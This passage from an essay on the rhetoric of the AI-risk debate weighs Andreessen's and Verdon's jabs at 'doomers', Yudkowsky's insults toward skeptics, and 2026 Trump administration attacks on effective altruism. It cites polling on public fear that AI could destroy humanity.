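Andreessen's joke condenses his argument about Baptists and bootleggers, with an inner party that profits and an outer party that believes. The short version is memorable but leaves out most of what a reader could check. The one checkable claim left is the "dark money", and it is at least partly wrong, since MIRI is a well-known organization and its support is public. Verdon's post makes a claim that could matter a great deal if it were true. Fear does harm people, and a campaign that frightened millions over nothing would be bad. But he did not estimate either harm, and whether the fear is over nothing is still in dispute.

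Doomers insult people too. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Yudkowsky had said people who expect human-level AI to take more than 30 years were no "smarter than a potted plant". The commenter thought this contempt was partly why replies to Yudkowsky, including Mechanize's, were so angry. The insult gave his opponents no new reason to change their forecasts.

The Trump administration took the ridicule further in September 2026, when the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" in February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, an under secretary, has called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) described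 the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation.

There is little sign that the attacks on effective altruism worked. Nolan and Forlini thought that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The attacks may not have caused any of that growth, because the heads of the leading AI companies were issuing their own warnings in the same weeks. But effective altruism was a poor target. Hardly any of that 63% can be effective altruists, so discrediting the movement gives most of them no reason to worry less.
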